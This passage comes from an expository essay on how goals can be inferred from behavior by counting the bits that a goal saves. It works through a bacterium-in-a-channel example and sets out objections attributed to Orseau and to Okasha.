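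The method also extends to cases in which nobody knows the goal. For example, researchers might suspect that a content recommendation program is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. They can then specify a range of possible goals and look for the ones that best predict the program's behavior.

### Whether any behavior fits some goal

Counting bits answers the simplest version of a familiar objection to all such methods, that any behavior fits some goal, if only the goal of doing exactly what the system did. Eight trials with two possible results each have 256 possible sequences, so specifying the goal "produce this exact sequence" takes 8 bits. Describing the same results as random wandering also takes 8 bits, so the goal saves none.

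The score for the mouse includes no penalty for specifying a goal. If researchers allowed a goal for every possible pattern of behavior, any system that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the highest score. So they have to either limit the range of goals before they look at the behavior, or infer a goal from some trials and test it on new ones.

The number of bits needed to name a goal depends on how many goals were plausible, and somebody has to decide that number. With 256 candidate substances instead of 16, naming aspartate would take 8 bits instead of 4, and the total of 8.6 bits would be worse than the total for random wandering. The choice matters less as evidence accumulates. After 100 arrivals, the goal saves about 93 bits before subtracting the 4 or 8 bits needed to name it.

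The choice of rival hypothesis has a more lasting effect. Orseau and colleagues point out that a program can describe any agent as a device if it includes instructions for working out what the agent would do. If we count only program length, these instructions add a fixed amount, and the advantage of describing a system by its goal can never exceed it. If we also count computing time, the time spent planning is counted against the device hypothesis but not the agent hypothesis, and almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for naming a goal. In the channel, that would raise the penalty from 4 bits to 8 and cancel the advantage gained from eight arrivals.

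Okasha raises the further difficulty that behavior often fits several goals equally well. In the channel, "seek food" predicts the eight arrivals as well as "seek whatever activates the aspartate receptor", because aspartate both feeds the cell and activates the receptor. More trials with aspartate would never separate the two hypotheses. But suppose the biologist runs eight trials with α-methylaspartate, which activates the receptor without feeding the cell, and the cell reaches it every time. Under the receptor hypothesis, these arrivals take 0.6 bits to encode. Under the food hypothesis they take 8, because with no food in the channel there is no reason to expect one end over the other. The biologist would think of running these trials only after learning what the receptor responds to.
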